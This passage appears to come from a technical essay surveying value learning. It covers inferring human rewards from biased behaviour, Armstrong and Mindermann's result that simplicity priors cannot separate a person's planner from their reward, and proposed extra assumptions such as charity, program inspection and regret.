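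They also proved that the advantage can be as large as we like. In the proof, one action has a reward of 0 and the other has an unknown reward $\theta$ between 1 and some large number $N$. A rational person always takes the second action, so an observer learns nothing about $\theta$. A Boltzmann-rational person takes it with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ at a temperature of 1, which is different for every $\theta$. The proof assumes that the observer knows these probabilities exactly. In practice, a person with $\theta = 5$ makes about seven mistakes in 1,000 choices and a person with $\theta = 6$ makes two or three, so an observer needs to see many choices to tell them apart.

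The advantage turns into a disadvantage if the observer misunderstands the bias. When Chan and colleagues' observer assumed Boltzmann rationality for agents with other biases, its conclusions could be worse than its initial beliefs. In one example, a short-sighted agent walks to a nearby reward because it can't see a larger one further away. The observer assumes that the agent saw both and infers that the distant reward can't be much better.

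Assuming the right type of bias often worked better than the Boltzmann assumption, even when the assumed strength was wrong. Confusing heavy discounting with a fixed planning horizon, both forms of short-sightedness, also worked better than ignoring short-sightedness. So a rough description of a bias can be useful, although an observer needs a precise one to learn more from a biased person than from a rational one. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot.

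### Learning the planner from data

If no one knows which biases a person has, the observer might try to learn them. Shah and colleagues represented the planner with a neural network that takes a map and a reward and produces a policy. Its structure is modelled on the step-by-step calculation of long-run values. Because every part is differentiable, the observer can adjust either the planner or the reward in small steps until the network's output matches the observed behaviour.

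They tested their two extra assumptions separately. In one version, the observer knows the reward in 7,000 of 8,000 tasks, learns the planner from those and then infers the reward in the other 1,000. In the other, the observer knows no rewards but assumes the person is close to optimal. The planner, a neural network, first learns to imitate a simulated optimal agent. It is then adjusted together with the estimated rewards to fit the person's behaviour.

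The tasks were 14-by-14 grids with rewards or penalties on seven squares. The 12 simulated demonstrators were an optimal agent, five biased agents and a noisy copy of each. The table gives the reward a perfect planner earned by using the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Demonstrator | Network assumes optimal | Network assumes Boltzmann | Learned, some rewards known | Learned, starting near optimal | Exact near-optimal planner |
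|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Myopic | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| Optimal with noise | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Naive with noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Average of all 12 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

Both learned planners did better on average than a network with a fixed assumption. But Shah and colleagues stress how much using a network reduces accuracy. The last column replaces the network with an exact planner that assumes near-optimal behaviour. For every demonstrator without noise, the exact planner did better than either learned planner, even though its assumption was wrong for five of the six. They suggest that assuming optimality can work so well here because a biased agent that still ends up at the best square has revealed the most important fact about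 the reward. With some noisy demonstrators, however, the exact planner failed almost completely, while the learned planners did not.

Without the initial training on an optimal agent, nothing led the network to favour a planner that seeks rewards over one that avoids them, and planning with the inferred rewards earned only 2.6% of the maximum. Yet on new maps with the walls moved, this version predicted 72.4% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 63.6% for the version with the initial training. A developer who chose between them by predictive accuracy would therefore have picked the version with the nearly useless reward.

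### Why the results differ

Several of these results seem to conflict. Skalse and Abate's theorems do not tolerate any error in the discount rate, while Hong and colleagues found that the damage from such errors was limited. Hong and colleagues saw steady improvement as the planner got better, while Chan and colleagues found that a common assumption can be worse than no inference at all. The studies made different assumptions:

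| Result | Possible rewards | Planner error | Test of the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong discount rates never tolerated | All | Any size | Exactly the right optimal policies |
| Tiny planner error, huge reward error | A few parameters | Tiny, aimed at the recorded actions | Distance from the true parameters |
| Reward error limited by planner error | A few parameters, unique answer | Averaged over typical data | Distance from the true parameters |
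| Boltzmann assumption worse than none | A short list | Often large | Probability given to the true reward |
| Learned planners earn 86 to 90% | One number per square | Partly corrected by learning | Reward earned by a perfect planner |

The results on discount rates disagree mainly because they allow different sets of possible rewards. If the reward can be any function, potential shaping can change it without changing the log probabilities, so $c = 0$ and Hong and colleagues' bound allows an infinite error. Skalse and Abate's proof uses exactly these changes. In Hong and colleagues' grids, only the reward at the goal was unknown, so shaping was impossible. Their reassuring result therefore applies to a real person only if we can describe the person's goals with a few parameters that we could identify from behaviour.

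The experiments disagree partly because of the size of the planner error. A Boltzmann-rational agent and one that plans only four steps ahead often behave very differently, so a bound proportional to the planner error gives only a weak guarantee in that case. The choice of test also matters. Suppose the true reward is 3 and the observer becomes certain that it is 2. The distance is only 1, but the log loss is infinite because the observer has ruled out the true reward. As data accumulate, an observer with a wrong planner can become more and more confident in a slightly wrong reward, so the log loss keeps growing while the distance stays the same.

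An observer who sees only behaviour can't check that the planner error in Hong and colleagues' bound is small, which limits the bound's usefulness. That error, $D(\theta^*)$, compares the person's behaviour with what the assumed planner would do under the *true* reward, which the observer doesn't know. The observer can calculate only $D(\tilde\theta)$, the mismatch under the inferred reward. In the two-door example, that mismatch is zero, but the observer still sends the helper through the wrong door.

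## Whether preferring simple explanations singles out a reward

An observer without a reliable model of how a person plans could still prefer simple explanations to complicated ones, as scientists routinely do. Any finite set of observations fits infinitely many theories, and if every possible pattern were equally likely, past observations would provide no evidence about future ones.

Suppose a machine that prints binary digits has printed 1 twenty times. If all sequences of 21 digits are equally likely, the next digit is as likely to be 0 as 1. But "print 1 forever" is a shorter instruction than "print 1 twenty times and then print 0", so an observer who favours short descriptions expects another 1. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a preference for simplicity generally gets around results like their theorem that every reward fits every policy, but they argue that it fails for inferring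 rewards from policies.

The standard measure of simplicity is *Kolmogorov complexity*. For a programming language $L$, the complexity $K_L(x)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs $x$. A string of a million 1s has very low complexity, while the record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits. A *simplicity prior* gives $x$ a probability proportional to $2^{-K_L(x)}$, so each extra bit halves the probability. No algorithm can calculate $K_L(x)$ for every $x$, so real methods can only approximate this prior.

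For a planner and a reward together, $K_L(p,R)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs both. Every compatible pair predicts the observed policy $\pi$ with certainty, so by Bayes' rule the behaviour leaves the odds between any two of them where the prior put them:

$$\frac{P(p_1,R_1 \mid \pi)}{P(p_2,R_2 \mid \pi)} = 2^{\,K_L(p_2,R_2)-K_L(p_1,R_1)} .$$

An observer who relies on simplicity therefore needs the right pair to be among the shortest of the compatible ones.

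### Why the degenerate pairs are short

In his post about the agent with a switch, Armstrong says he expected Kolmogorov complexity to help identify the reward, but found that it didn't. The later paper states the reason precisely, using six operations on deterministic policies, planners and rewards.

| Operation | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | A planner $p$ | The pair $(p, 0)$, with the zero reward |
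| $f_2$ | A reward $R$ | The pair $(p_g, R)$, with the greedy planner |
| $f_3$ | A pair $(p,R)$ | The policy $p(R)$ |
| $f_4$ | A pair $(p,R)$ | The negated pair $(-p,-R)$ |
| $f_5$ | A policy $\pi$ | The planner $p_\pi$ that returns $\pi$ for every reward |
| $f_6$ | A policy $\pi$ | The reward $R_\pi$, which is 1 for the action $\pi$ takes and 0 otherwise |

Each operation takes very little code. The greedy planner needs a loop over the available actions that stores the best one so far. In Python, the planner $p_\pi$ is `lambda R: pi`, which is 12 characters, or 96 bits.

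Chaining the operations turns any compatible pair into a degenerate one. Starting from $(p,R)$, applying $f_3$, then $f_5$, then $f_1$ gives the indifferent pair $(p_\pi, 0)$. Applying $f_3$, then $f_6$, then $f_2$ instead gives the greedy pair $(p_g, R_\pi)$, and applying $f_4$ to the greedy pair gives the negated greedy pair.

Armstrong and Mindermann call a language *$c$-reasonable* if applying any of these three chains, or $f_4$ alone, never raises the complexity of a pair by more than $c$ bits. Every general-purpose language meets this condition for some $c$, because a programmer can attach the code for these operations to the program for the original pair. How much the condition means depends on how small $c$ is.

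The proof is now short. Let $(p,R)$ be the simplest of all the pairs compatible with $\pi$. The first chain turns it into the indifferent pair, so

$$K_L(p_\pi, 0) \;\leq\; K_L(p,R) + c .$$

The indifferent pair is therefore within $c$ bits of the minimum, and the other two chains give the same result for the greedy pair and its negation. We don't need to know what the simplest pair is or how long its program is. If someone finds a much shorter explanation of human behaviour, the degenerate pairs get shorter too, because their programs can include it as a component.

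### A reward and its negative

The operation $f_4$ also settles how a reasonable pair compares with its negation. Negating a pair adds at most $c$ bits, and negating it again restores the original, so

$$K_L(-p,-R) \leq K_L(p,R) + c \quad\text{and}\quad K_L(p,R) \leq K_L(-p,-R) + c .$$

The two complexities differ by at most $c$. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that complexity does not distinguish a reasonable human reward function from its negative.

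Even a small difference in bits can mean large odds. If $c$ is 50, the theorem still allows the prior to favour one of the two accounts by $2^{50}$ to 1, about a quadrillion to 1. But the account with the correct sign need not be the shorter one. Suppose a person's reward is $-1$ for pain and 0 otherwise, and the planner looks for the highest total. The negated account has a reward of 1 for pain and a planner that looks for the lowest total. Changing the planner can be as simple as replacing one comparison sign with another, which adds no length, and the negated reward is one character shorter because it has no minus sign. At 8 bits per character, the prior favours the account on which the person likes pain by 256 to 1, purely because of how the language writes negative numbers. For a person whose reward is 1 for pleasure, it favours the correct account by the same amount.

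### The odds in bits

Suppose that the shortest program for a person's policy takes 1,000 bits, a degenerate pair takes 1,050, and the pair that a thoughtful psychologist would endorse takes 1,200. A real human policy would take far more, but only the differences affect the odds. The prior then favours the degenerate pair by

$$2^{1200-1050} = 2^{150} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{45}$$

to 1.

Banning the three degenerate pairs by name wouldn't help much, because the planner $p_\pi$ fits the observed policy with any reward. Combined with an arbitrary reward that takes 100 bits to write, it makes a pair of about 1,150 bits, which is still $2^{50}$ times as probable under the prior as the psychologist's pair. Any other reward that adds fewer than 150 bits to $p_\pi$ also gives a more probable pair than the psychologist's.

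Under a simplicity prior, behaviour provides some evidence about the reward, unlike under the prior that treated all planners on the two-button machine as equally likely. Suppose the psychologist's reward takes 250 bits by itself. An irrelevant reward of the same length would need the planner $p_\pi$, which takes about 1,300 bits, to explain the behaviour. The psychologist's pair is 100 bits shorter because its reward helps to explain what the person does, so the behaviour favours that reward over the irrelevant one by $2^{100}$ to 1. But the behaviour gives nearly the same support to the negative of the psychologist's reward. The prior also favoured the zero reward over the psychologist's by about $2^{250}$ to 1, so the zero reward remains more probable even after the behaviour is observed.

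### The conjecture about the reasonable pair

The two theorems don't establish how complex the reasonable pair is. It could be hundreds of bits above the minimum, as in the example, or at the minimum. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a reasonable pair is not close to the minimum, but they can't prove it because they have no formal definition of "reasonable" beyond agreement with human judgements about rationality. A definition precise enough for a proof would come close to solving the whole problem, since a computer could then search for the pair that best satisfied it.

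Their first argument is that a reasonable account of a person has to contain a lot of detail. In an experiment by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, a bias known as *anchoring*. A reasonable account has to give the size of this effect for each product, explain why it appears to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and do the same for every other bias. Given a planner and a reward, one can calculate how much the person loses to bias in each situation, and for a real human these losses would fill a huge and irregular table. In the indifferent and greedy pairs the loss is always zero, and in the negated greedy pair it is the same at every step.

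This shows that a reasonable pair is complicated, but not that it is more complicated than the other compatible pairs. The policy specifies what the person would pay for chocolate after writing down each possible number, so every compatible pair must contain that information. The reasonable pair adds the judgement that paying more after writing down a high number is a mistake, while paying more for chocolate that tastes better isn't.

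The second argument is that such judgements are contingent, so the policy doesn't determine them. Miller (1984) found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. The Allais paradox is a pair of choices between lotteries in which a common pattern of answers violates expected utility theory. When Slovic and Tversky (1974) asked people about it, the participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. The order of the questions in a survey can also change what people say about their own values. If two observers can know the same policy and still divide it differently into goals and mistakes, the division depends on something other than the policy.

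As a rough illustration, suppose that dividing up a policy takes 150 yes-or-no judgements, each of which could reasonably go either way. There are then $2^{150}$ possible divisions, but fewer than $2^{140}$ programs shorter than 140 bits. So even if the programs receive the policy as input, fewer than one division in a thousand has a program that short. But the division we want might be one of these exceptions. If the correct judgements all follow from some short rule, the program that produces them needs to be only about as long as the rule.

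Armstrong and Mindermann therefore add a third argument, that people have looked for such a rule for thousands of years without success. Economists use the theory of revealed preference, which assumes that people choose rationally, but applied strictly it implies that anyone who fails to reach an achievable goal wanted to fail. Armstrong and Mindermann call this record of failure indicative but not a proof, which seems right, since most sciences had a similar record a century before they succeeded.

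The conjecture was also the main concern of one NeurIPS reviewer of the Armstrong and Mindermann paper. The draft under review assumed that describing the policy together with its biases takes more than $5C$ bits beyond describing the policy alone, for some constant $C$. The reviewer called this a strong assumption without a justification, and said that the 5 seemed to be there to make the proof work and that the result might mean very little without an upper limit on $C$. The reviewer raised the score after the authors explained why the biases should be complex even given the policy, and considered the part about simplicity the paper's main contribution. Another reviewer objected that the paper made such strong claims about human behaviour without an experiment on humans.

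The final paper drops this assumption and its constant, but $c$ raises the same question. It still has no numerical limit, and if it were 10,000 bits, we could infer little about a pair's probability from its being "within $c$ of the minimum". With 8-bit characters, the operations above would make $c$ a few hundred bits, and a more compact language would make it smaller. The conjecture therefore requires that the judgements in a reasonable pair take more bits to describe than a few lines of code. This is much easier to believe than that they take more bits than the policy itself.

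### Changing the measure of simplicity

The complexity of an explanation depends on the language it is written in. In ordinary induction, this matters less as data accumulate. If a program in one language can translate another, switching between them changes an explanation's complexity by at most the length of the translator, and wrong theories eventually make enough wrong predictions to outweigh that fixed advantage. Compatible pairs never make a wrong prediction about the person, so more data cannot remove an advantage that the choice of language gives one of them.

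Armstrong and Mindermann grant that the reasonable pair is exceptionally simple in some languages. We could design a language that represents the pair with a single symbol, but only if we already knew the pair. A less blatant choice would be a language with short words for "want", "mistake" and "temptation". The psychologist's account might well be shorter than the degenerate ones in that language, but the observer would then be relying on the theory of human nature that the designer built into the vocabulary.

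**Running time.** The greedy pair is a wasteful way to compute a policy. To choose an action, the greedy planner looks up the reward of every available action, and each lookup runs the whole policy again. So we might count time as well as length, for example with a measure based on the work of Leonid Levin:

$$Kt_L(p,R) = \min_{\alpha_p, \alpha_R}\; \Bigl[\, \ell(\alpha_p) + \ell(\alpha_R) + \log t \,\Bigr],$$

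where $\alpha_p$ and $\alpha_R$ are programs for the planner and the reward, $\ell$ is the length of a program, and $t$ is the time they take to run together. The indifferent pair escapes this penalty entirely. It runs the policy once and ignores the reward, so it takes about as long as the policy does. If someone finds a faster way to compute the policy, the indifferent pair can use that too.

This measure barely penalises even the greedy pair. With 1,000 available actions, the pair takes about 1,000 times as long, which adds about 10 bits. A stricter measure adds the time itself instead of its logarithm, so if one decision takes a million operations, the greedy pair's penalty is 999 million. Armstrong and Mindermann avoid this by letting the planner read the reward's source code. A planner that recognises the form "1 if this is the action $\pi$ takes" can run $\pi$ once and return that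 action. They only sketch this proof, and unlike the result for the indifferent pair, it needs the assumption that the planner can read the source code.

People's goals may be simple even though their thinking is complicated, or the reverse, so an observer might penalise the complexity of only the reward or only the planner. Penalising only the reward's complexity selects the indifferent pair, because no reward is simpler than zero. If the observer penalises only the planner's complexity, the greedy pair and its negation receive almost no penalty. Armstrong describes the complexity as moving between the two parts while the total stays about the same, so limiting it in one part moves it into the other.

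**Equal complexity in both parts.** Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, since each puts nearly all its complexity in one of the two. But another degenerate pair meets the requirement. Suppose the planner ignores the reward and follows $\pi$ on odd-numbered steps, and acts greedily on even-numbered ones. The reward is zero on odd steps and $R_\pi$ on even steps. If the policy's 1,000 bits divide evenly between odd and even steps, the planner and the reward each take a little over 500. This pair has no more to do with what the person wants than the other three. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a construction of this kind, and say that most suggestions along these lines come from a desire to get around the theorem rather than from a principled view of planners and rewards. It is hard to think of an independent reason why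 a person's goals and mental habits should take the same number of bits to describe.

A more promising idea is to explain 1,000 people's behavior with one shared planner and a separate reward for each person. This excludes the indifferent planner, which would make everyone behave identically. The paper doesn't discuss this proposal, but its proof still works for the greedy planner. Given any shared explanation, a short program can compute all 1,000 policies, turn each into a greedy reward, and attach the greedy planner. The length of the greedy explanation is therefore still within a constant of the shortest. Negating the planner and all the rewards also gives an explanation within a constant of the shortest.

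The proposal does better if the observer has to describe each person's reward separately, without reusing material from the others. Suppose there are 1,000 people, and each policy takes 1,000 bits to describe, of which 900 are the same for everyone. The greedy explanation repeats the common part in every reward, so it takes about a million bits. An explanation that puts the common part in the planner takes 900 bits once and 100 bits per person, or about 101,000 in total, which is much shorter.

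Unfortunately, people also share goals. If everyone wants to avoid pain, the simplest explanation records this in the planner, as a general tendency to move away from painful things, and the 1,000 rewards then contain only what distinguishes one person's behaviour from another's. A helper that maximised one of these rewards would have no reason to spare anyone pain. The sharing rule favours explanations that separate what is common from what is individual, which is not the same as separating what people want from how they plan.

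All these arguments concern the length or running time of programs. Machine-learning developers usually impose simplicity in other ways, such as keeping the weights of a neural network small, and the proofs don't apply directly to those methods. But Shah and colleagues' search for a simple planner, which failed without initial training on an optimal agent, suggests that the problem isn't limited to Kolmogorov complexity.

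### Whether the argument proves too much

Readers of the paper have objected that the same argument would make simplicity useless in physics, a conclusion few people accept. A physical theory also has two parts, a set of laws and a set of initial conditions, which together produce the history of the world. We can mechanically build degenerate versions of it. In one, the initial conditions are empty and the laws state the entire history. In another, the initial conditions contain the entire history and the laws do nothing. Both can use the shortest description of the true theory as a component, so both are only slightly longer than that description.

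The degenerate versions are harmless for prediction. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post that continues the paper's argument, compares general relativity with a theory that makes identical predictions. No data will change the odds between the two, but this doesn't matter in practice because anyone who wants a prediction can use either. Two rewards that predict the same human behaviour aren't interchangeable, because a helper acts on the reward alone.

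The objection applies again when we ask what *would* have happened in different circumstances. If the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs had missed the Earth, they might have survived, but the laws that simply state the history imply that they would have died anyway. So the division into laws and initial conditions does matter for some questions, and a physicist who could observe only one history might be in a position like the observer's.

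Physicists can often measure and set the initial conditions. Dropping a ball from one metre and then from two tests whether the laws predict the effect of height correctly, and laws that ignore height fail the test. The equivalent for a person would be to install a different reward in the same planner. Nobody can measure the reward independently or set it, so the observer cannot test a proposed planner, the counterpart of the laws, in this way.

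### The brain's own algorithm

A better objection accepts both theorems and denies the conjecture. Human behaviour comes from a brain, and perhaps the shortest program for that behaviour has the same parts as the brain, with goals in one place and planning in another. The reasonable pair would then need only slightly more bits than the policy, say 1,010 instead of 1,200. The degenerate pairs would still need 1,050, because they consist of that program plus a wrapper. The prior would therefore favour the reasonable pair by a factor of $2^{40}$, or about a trillion to 1. Both theorems would still hold, since the first requires only that the degenerate pairs be *close* to the minimum.

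I don't think the arguments from detail, contingency and past failure rule this out. But it depends on the shortest program having the right structure, and there are several reasons to doubt that. One is that the program might simulate physics and include instructions for locating the person, rather than resemble a brain. Goals would then appear nowhere in the code.

Even a program that resembles a brain probably won't have exactly two parts. Suppose it has ten, including habits, emotions, moral beliefs and a sense of what other people expect. Somebody has to decide which parts a helper should serve and which it should improve on. There are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ ways to sort ten parts into two groups, and specifying any of them takes only 10 bits. If each can be written as a planner and a reward, the prior favors them over the degenerate pairs but can't single one out, because they are all about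 the same length. The prior therefore doesn't settle whether a fear of embarrassment is one of the person's goals or an obstacle to them.

*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* distinguishes two reasons for treating a system as having preferences. One is to predict the system, which is why, in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account, we treat it as having beliefs and desires. The other is to satisfy its preferences, and the best model for one purpose need not be the best for the other. In comments on another post, Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a complete and perfect model of the human brain would help. Byrnes guessed that it wouldn't unless one also had a function that takes the model and returns the person's beliefs, preferences and biases. How to justify such a function is a question about evidence and assumptions beyond behaviour.

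Simplicity seems to guide everyday judgements about motives. Suppose a man gives to charity only when the programme prints donors' names, and never asks what the charity does with the money. He may want to help the poor but have odd blind spots that produce this pattern, or he may want people to think him generous. Most of us would choose the second account because it is simpler. But he has much the same planner in both accounts, one that pursues what he wants with ordinary competence, so we use simplicity only to choose between the rewards. If we negate both the planner and the reward in each account, he is trying either to harm the poor or to look mean, and failing. The second of these is still simpler, by about the same margin.

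## What assumptions and evidence beyond behaviour can single out a reward

Christiano argued, without proving any theorems, that inferring goals stays hard even with unlimited data and computation. His *easy goal inference problem* is to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what a human wants, given that human's complete policy and unlimited computing power. He considered even this problem wide open.

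The hard part is modelling the person's mistakes, which Christiano calls "the main affair". He doubts that describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals is any easier than describing their behaviour completely. It isn't clear what a person without mistakes would do. The most likely principled answer to what the human brain optimises is something like reproductive success, which nobody wants a helper to maximise. Cognitive science might one day give a better answer, but he thinks it is more likely to show that the question was badly defined.

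He makes an exception for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, where people behave roughly rationally and a simple model of their errors is close enough. He expects the same method to fail for designing a city or running a company.

### How people agree about what others want

People nevertheless solve some version of this problem every day. They often agree that someone is angry, or that drink has impaired someone's judgement. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues point out in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* that people can infer a goal even from actions that fail, and so can help someone who is about to fail.

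Armstrong and Mindermann note that their theorem applies to human observers too. If people agree about each other's goals, they must share priors that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, because they concern which rewards are likely and what counts as approximately rational. The assumptions enter through the prior over planners in

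$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\, P(p).$$

Suppose an observer thinks that people are 99 times as likely to have an ordinary planner $p$ as its negation $-p$, and initially considers $R$ and $-R$ equally likely. If only $(p,R)$ and $(-p,-R)$ fit the behaviour, the odds for $R$ become 99 to 1. Watching for longer doesn't change these odds, which come entirely from the assumption about planners.

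Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead assume that agents plan a little, act, and plan again, so a failed action can be a sign of limited planning rather than a wish to fail. An observer without any such assumption could reach strange conclusions. In a discussion of *How an alien theory of mind might be unlearnable*, one participant imagines an alien who sees many profitable trades that we aren't making and concludes that we don't want to be rich. Another suggests pointing out a trade to see whether the person takes it, but admits that working out what people have noticed may be intractable.

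In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong proposes extracting the assumptions people already use to infer values and giving them to machines. This method would work for everybody, whereas learning one person's values doesn't reveal anyone else's. He goes further and says these assumptions are part of the definition of human values.

A commenter replied that people's methods of inferring preferences are as hard to identify as the preferences themselves. Armstrong agreed that extracting these methods is no easier, but did not think the task insoluble. The commenter also worried that a machine would copy people's mistakes. If I think you want one thing but would change my mind after reflection, a machine that copies my present judgement will serve the wrong goal.

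### Hume's gap and the principle of charity

The philosopher David Hume held that statements about what *is* the case never imply what *ought* to be without a further premise. Armstrong and Mindermann regard their theorem as an instance of this gap, with behaviour as the "is" and the reward as the "ought".

The comparison works better when "reward" means what a person wants than when it means what a helper should act on. Whether someone wants money seems to be a fact about that person, so if behaviour leaves it open, other facts, perhaps about the brain, might settle it. Whether a helper should act on that wish when the person is drunk, or would rather not have the wish, is a question about what ought to happen, which a brain scan can't answer. An observer who intends to maximise the inferred reward has to answer both questions.

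Philosophers of language face a similar problem. Suppose a speaker of an unknown language utters a sentence whenever it rains. The sentence may mean that it is raining, or it may mean that the sun is out and the speaker is wrong every time. In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), Donald Davidson argued that an interpreter must assume that the speaker's beliefs are mostly true by the interpreter's own standards. Davidson treated this *principle of charity* as a condition for interpreting anyone at all, so no observation of the speaker could support it.

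In his 1974 paper "Radical Interpretation", David Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man, Karl, and has to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Two of Lewis's principles apply directly to planners and rewards. The rationalization principle requires that the beliefs and desires we attribute to Karl give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis's version of the principle of charity requires that Karl mostly believes and desires what he ought to, by our standards and given the life he has led.

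On the two-button machine, the rationalization principle rules out the indifferent pair, because a person who wants nothing has no reason to press anything. It also rules out every pair in which the person works against their own goals. It doesn't rule out the greedy pair, because a person who wants to press exactly these buttons has a good reason to press them. The principle of charity rules out the greedy pair if we think pressing exactly these buttons is an odd thing to want for its own sake.

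These principles can conflict when an unusual belief and an unusual desire explain the same choice. In the cup game, Ann thought the coin was probably under the left cup, while Ben thought both cups were equally likely to hold it but cared more about winning on the left. If nothing suggested that the coin was on the left, charity about beliefs favours explaining the bet by Ben's beliefs and desires, while charity about desires favours Ann's, because a win is ordinarily worth the same wherever the coin was. An interpreter has to decide which unusual attitude is easier to accept, and may be wrong about someone whose beliefs or desires really are unusual.

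### Alice calls

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a hand of poker in which Alice and Bob are the last two players. The shared cards are the seven of hearts, the ten of clubs, the ten of spades, the queen of clubs and the king of diamonds. Alice holds the kings of clubs and hearts, which give her a full house. She can call and compare hands with Bob, or fold and let him win.

The only hand that beats Alice's is the other two tens. Bob could hold any of 990 pairs of cards, so if each is equally likely, Alice wins with probability $989/990$, or 99.9%. But Bob has been betting very confidently, and someone judging by that might think he has the tens.

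Alice may want the money. Or she may want Bob, and hope to flatter him by letting him win a big hand. In this situation the two rewards are exact negatives of each other. Let $q$ be her probability of winning if she calls, let $s$ be the amount at stake either way, and count folding as zero. The expected value of calling is

$$(2q-1)\,s \ \text{ if she wants the money}, \qquad -(2q-1)\,s \ \text{ if she wants to lose to Bob}.$$

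| | Judges by the cards ($q = 0.999$) | Judges by Bob's manner (say $q = 0.3$) |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the money | Calls | Folds |
| Wants to lose to Bob | Folds | Calls |

When Alice calls in a poker game, she either wants the money and expects to win based on the cards, or wants to lose and expects to lose based on her reading of Bob. Her planner is rational in both cases, so the ambiguity arises even when people don't sabotage themselves.

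Armstrong concedes that more observation would help in practice. We could watch how Alice responds when Bob flirts, listen to what she tells her closest friends, or see what she does after glimpsing his cards. But we interpret those actions using assumptions about how people in love or in need of money behave. Without those assumptions, we could not rule out an agent who wants Bob but acts in every situation exactly as a money-loving Alice would. Armstrong calls such agents perfectly plausible, though not "human" by our models of what that means.

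### Looking inside the algorithm

Suppose we can read the program that Alice runs. In one version, a function called `card_estimate` takes her cards and the board and returns a number `P_win`, and she calls if the number is above 0.5. In another, a function called `player_estimate` takes Bob's behaviour and returns `P_win`, and she calls if it is *below* 0.5. Alice calls in this hand under either program. Armstrong and Mindermann say that she clearly wants money if she runs the first program and clearly wants Bob if she runs the second.

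This conclusion depends on the names. A programmer chose the label `P_win`, and nothing in a brain has a label. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* shows how much can depend on one variable. Here the program combines two estimates,

$$P_{\text{win}} = a\,h_1(\text{her cards, the board}) + (1-a)\,h_2(\text{Bob's behaviour}),$$

and calls if the result is above 0.5. The value of $h_1$ rises with the quality of her hand, so there is little doubt about what it measures. Suppose that $h_2$ falls when Bob looks confident, and that $a = 0$, so Alice relies on $h_2$ alone and folds. If a low $h_2$ means "Bob has a strong hand", she folds to save money. But she may think Bob is a habitual bluffer, in which case a low $h_2$ means "Bob has a weak hand" and she folds in order to lose to him. The program is the same in both cases.

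How $h_2$ changes and what inputs it takes could make one reading of it more credible. Suppose $h_2$ learns from experience, and its value for a given kind of behaviour decreases whenever Bob turns out to have had a good hand. Or suppose it also takes Alice's cards as an input and increases when they are better. In either case, it would be more reasonable to treat $h_2$ as an estimate of Alice's chance of winning.

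A variable can also represent something badly. Suppose that in the word game Codenames, Bob says "aquatic" to make Alice pick "dolphin", but her program for measuring how closely Bob associates words picks "New York", and every correction moves it further from his real associations. This evidence alone fits a program for misunderstanding Bob as well as it fits one for understanding him. If the program is part of a larger model that Alice uses whenever she sees Bob or thinks about him, we have better grounds for saying that she is trying to understand him and failing.

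*Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically* tests whether a particular symbol is well grounded for a particular concept by measuring how closely the two correlate. A thermostat's internal variables, for example, correlate poorly with temperature.

Correlation can establish what Alice believes, but not whether she wants to win or lose. Suppose we have confirmed that `P_win` tracks her real chance of winning, and that she calls when it is high. We can still describe her as someone who wants to lose and reliably chooses the action that makes losing less likely. No separate part of her program contradicts this description. To exclude it, we have to assume that she wants the outcomes her program selects.

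Armstrong makes this assumption explicit in his proposal for humans. People build small mental models of real or imagined situations and label some outcomes in them as better than others. He calls a model with its label a *proto-preference*, and assumes that a person's actual preferences are some combination of their proto-preferences. The theorem does not apply to this approach because two people with the same policy can have different mental models.

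The commenter found this more specific than earlier versions, but pointed out that someone still has to decide which models and labels belong to the person. If I imagine what you want, my brain contains a model of you with its own labels, and those are not my preferences. It is also unclear whether reflexes express values. Armstrong thinks they don't, though a person's attitude to their own reflexes does. The models also include the person's misunderstandings. Someone with mistaken ideas about engineering has labelled outcomes in a mistaken model, and a helper that understands engineering must translate those labels into its own model. The commenter predicted that most neuroscientists would say they could not extract such models now or within ten years.

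### Regret as evidence of error

People also say when they think they have made a mistake, and an observer could use this expressed regret as evidence about their reward. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I* lists several ways to access the models people use to judge themselves, including regret, surprise, and statements made when people tend to be truthful.

The simplest is to treat it as a sign of a bad decision. If a person takes action $a$ in state $s$ and regrets it, the observer keeps only rewards under which some other action would have been better, given what the person knew:

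$$A_R^*(s,a) < 0 .$$

This rule helps with the smoker who wants to quit. Regret after every cigarette counts against a reward for smoking, even though smoking is the person's most common action. The rule can also separate $R$ from $-R$, because in a single choice between two actions, a regretted action that was worse under $R$ was better under $-R$. The rule eliminates the zero reward, under which nothing is a mistake, and the greedy reward $R_\pi$, under which everything the person does is right. The negated greedy reward survives, because under it every action the person takes is a mistake. The observer can eliminate it by also treating a lack of regret as a sign that the action was right.

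But people regret good decisions that turn out badly. Suppose Alice wants the money and calls with a 99.9% chance of winning. Bob turns over two tens and wins, and she says, "I should have folded." Given the odds, calling was the best action for winning money and the worst for losing it to Bob, so the rule eliminates the reward Alice has and keeps its negative.

Part I instead describes regret as a mismatch between what the person's model predicted and what happened. The observer would then keep rewards under which the outcome was worse than expected:

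$$R(h_n) < \text{the value the person expected}.$$

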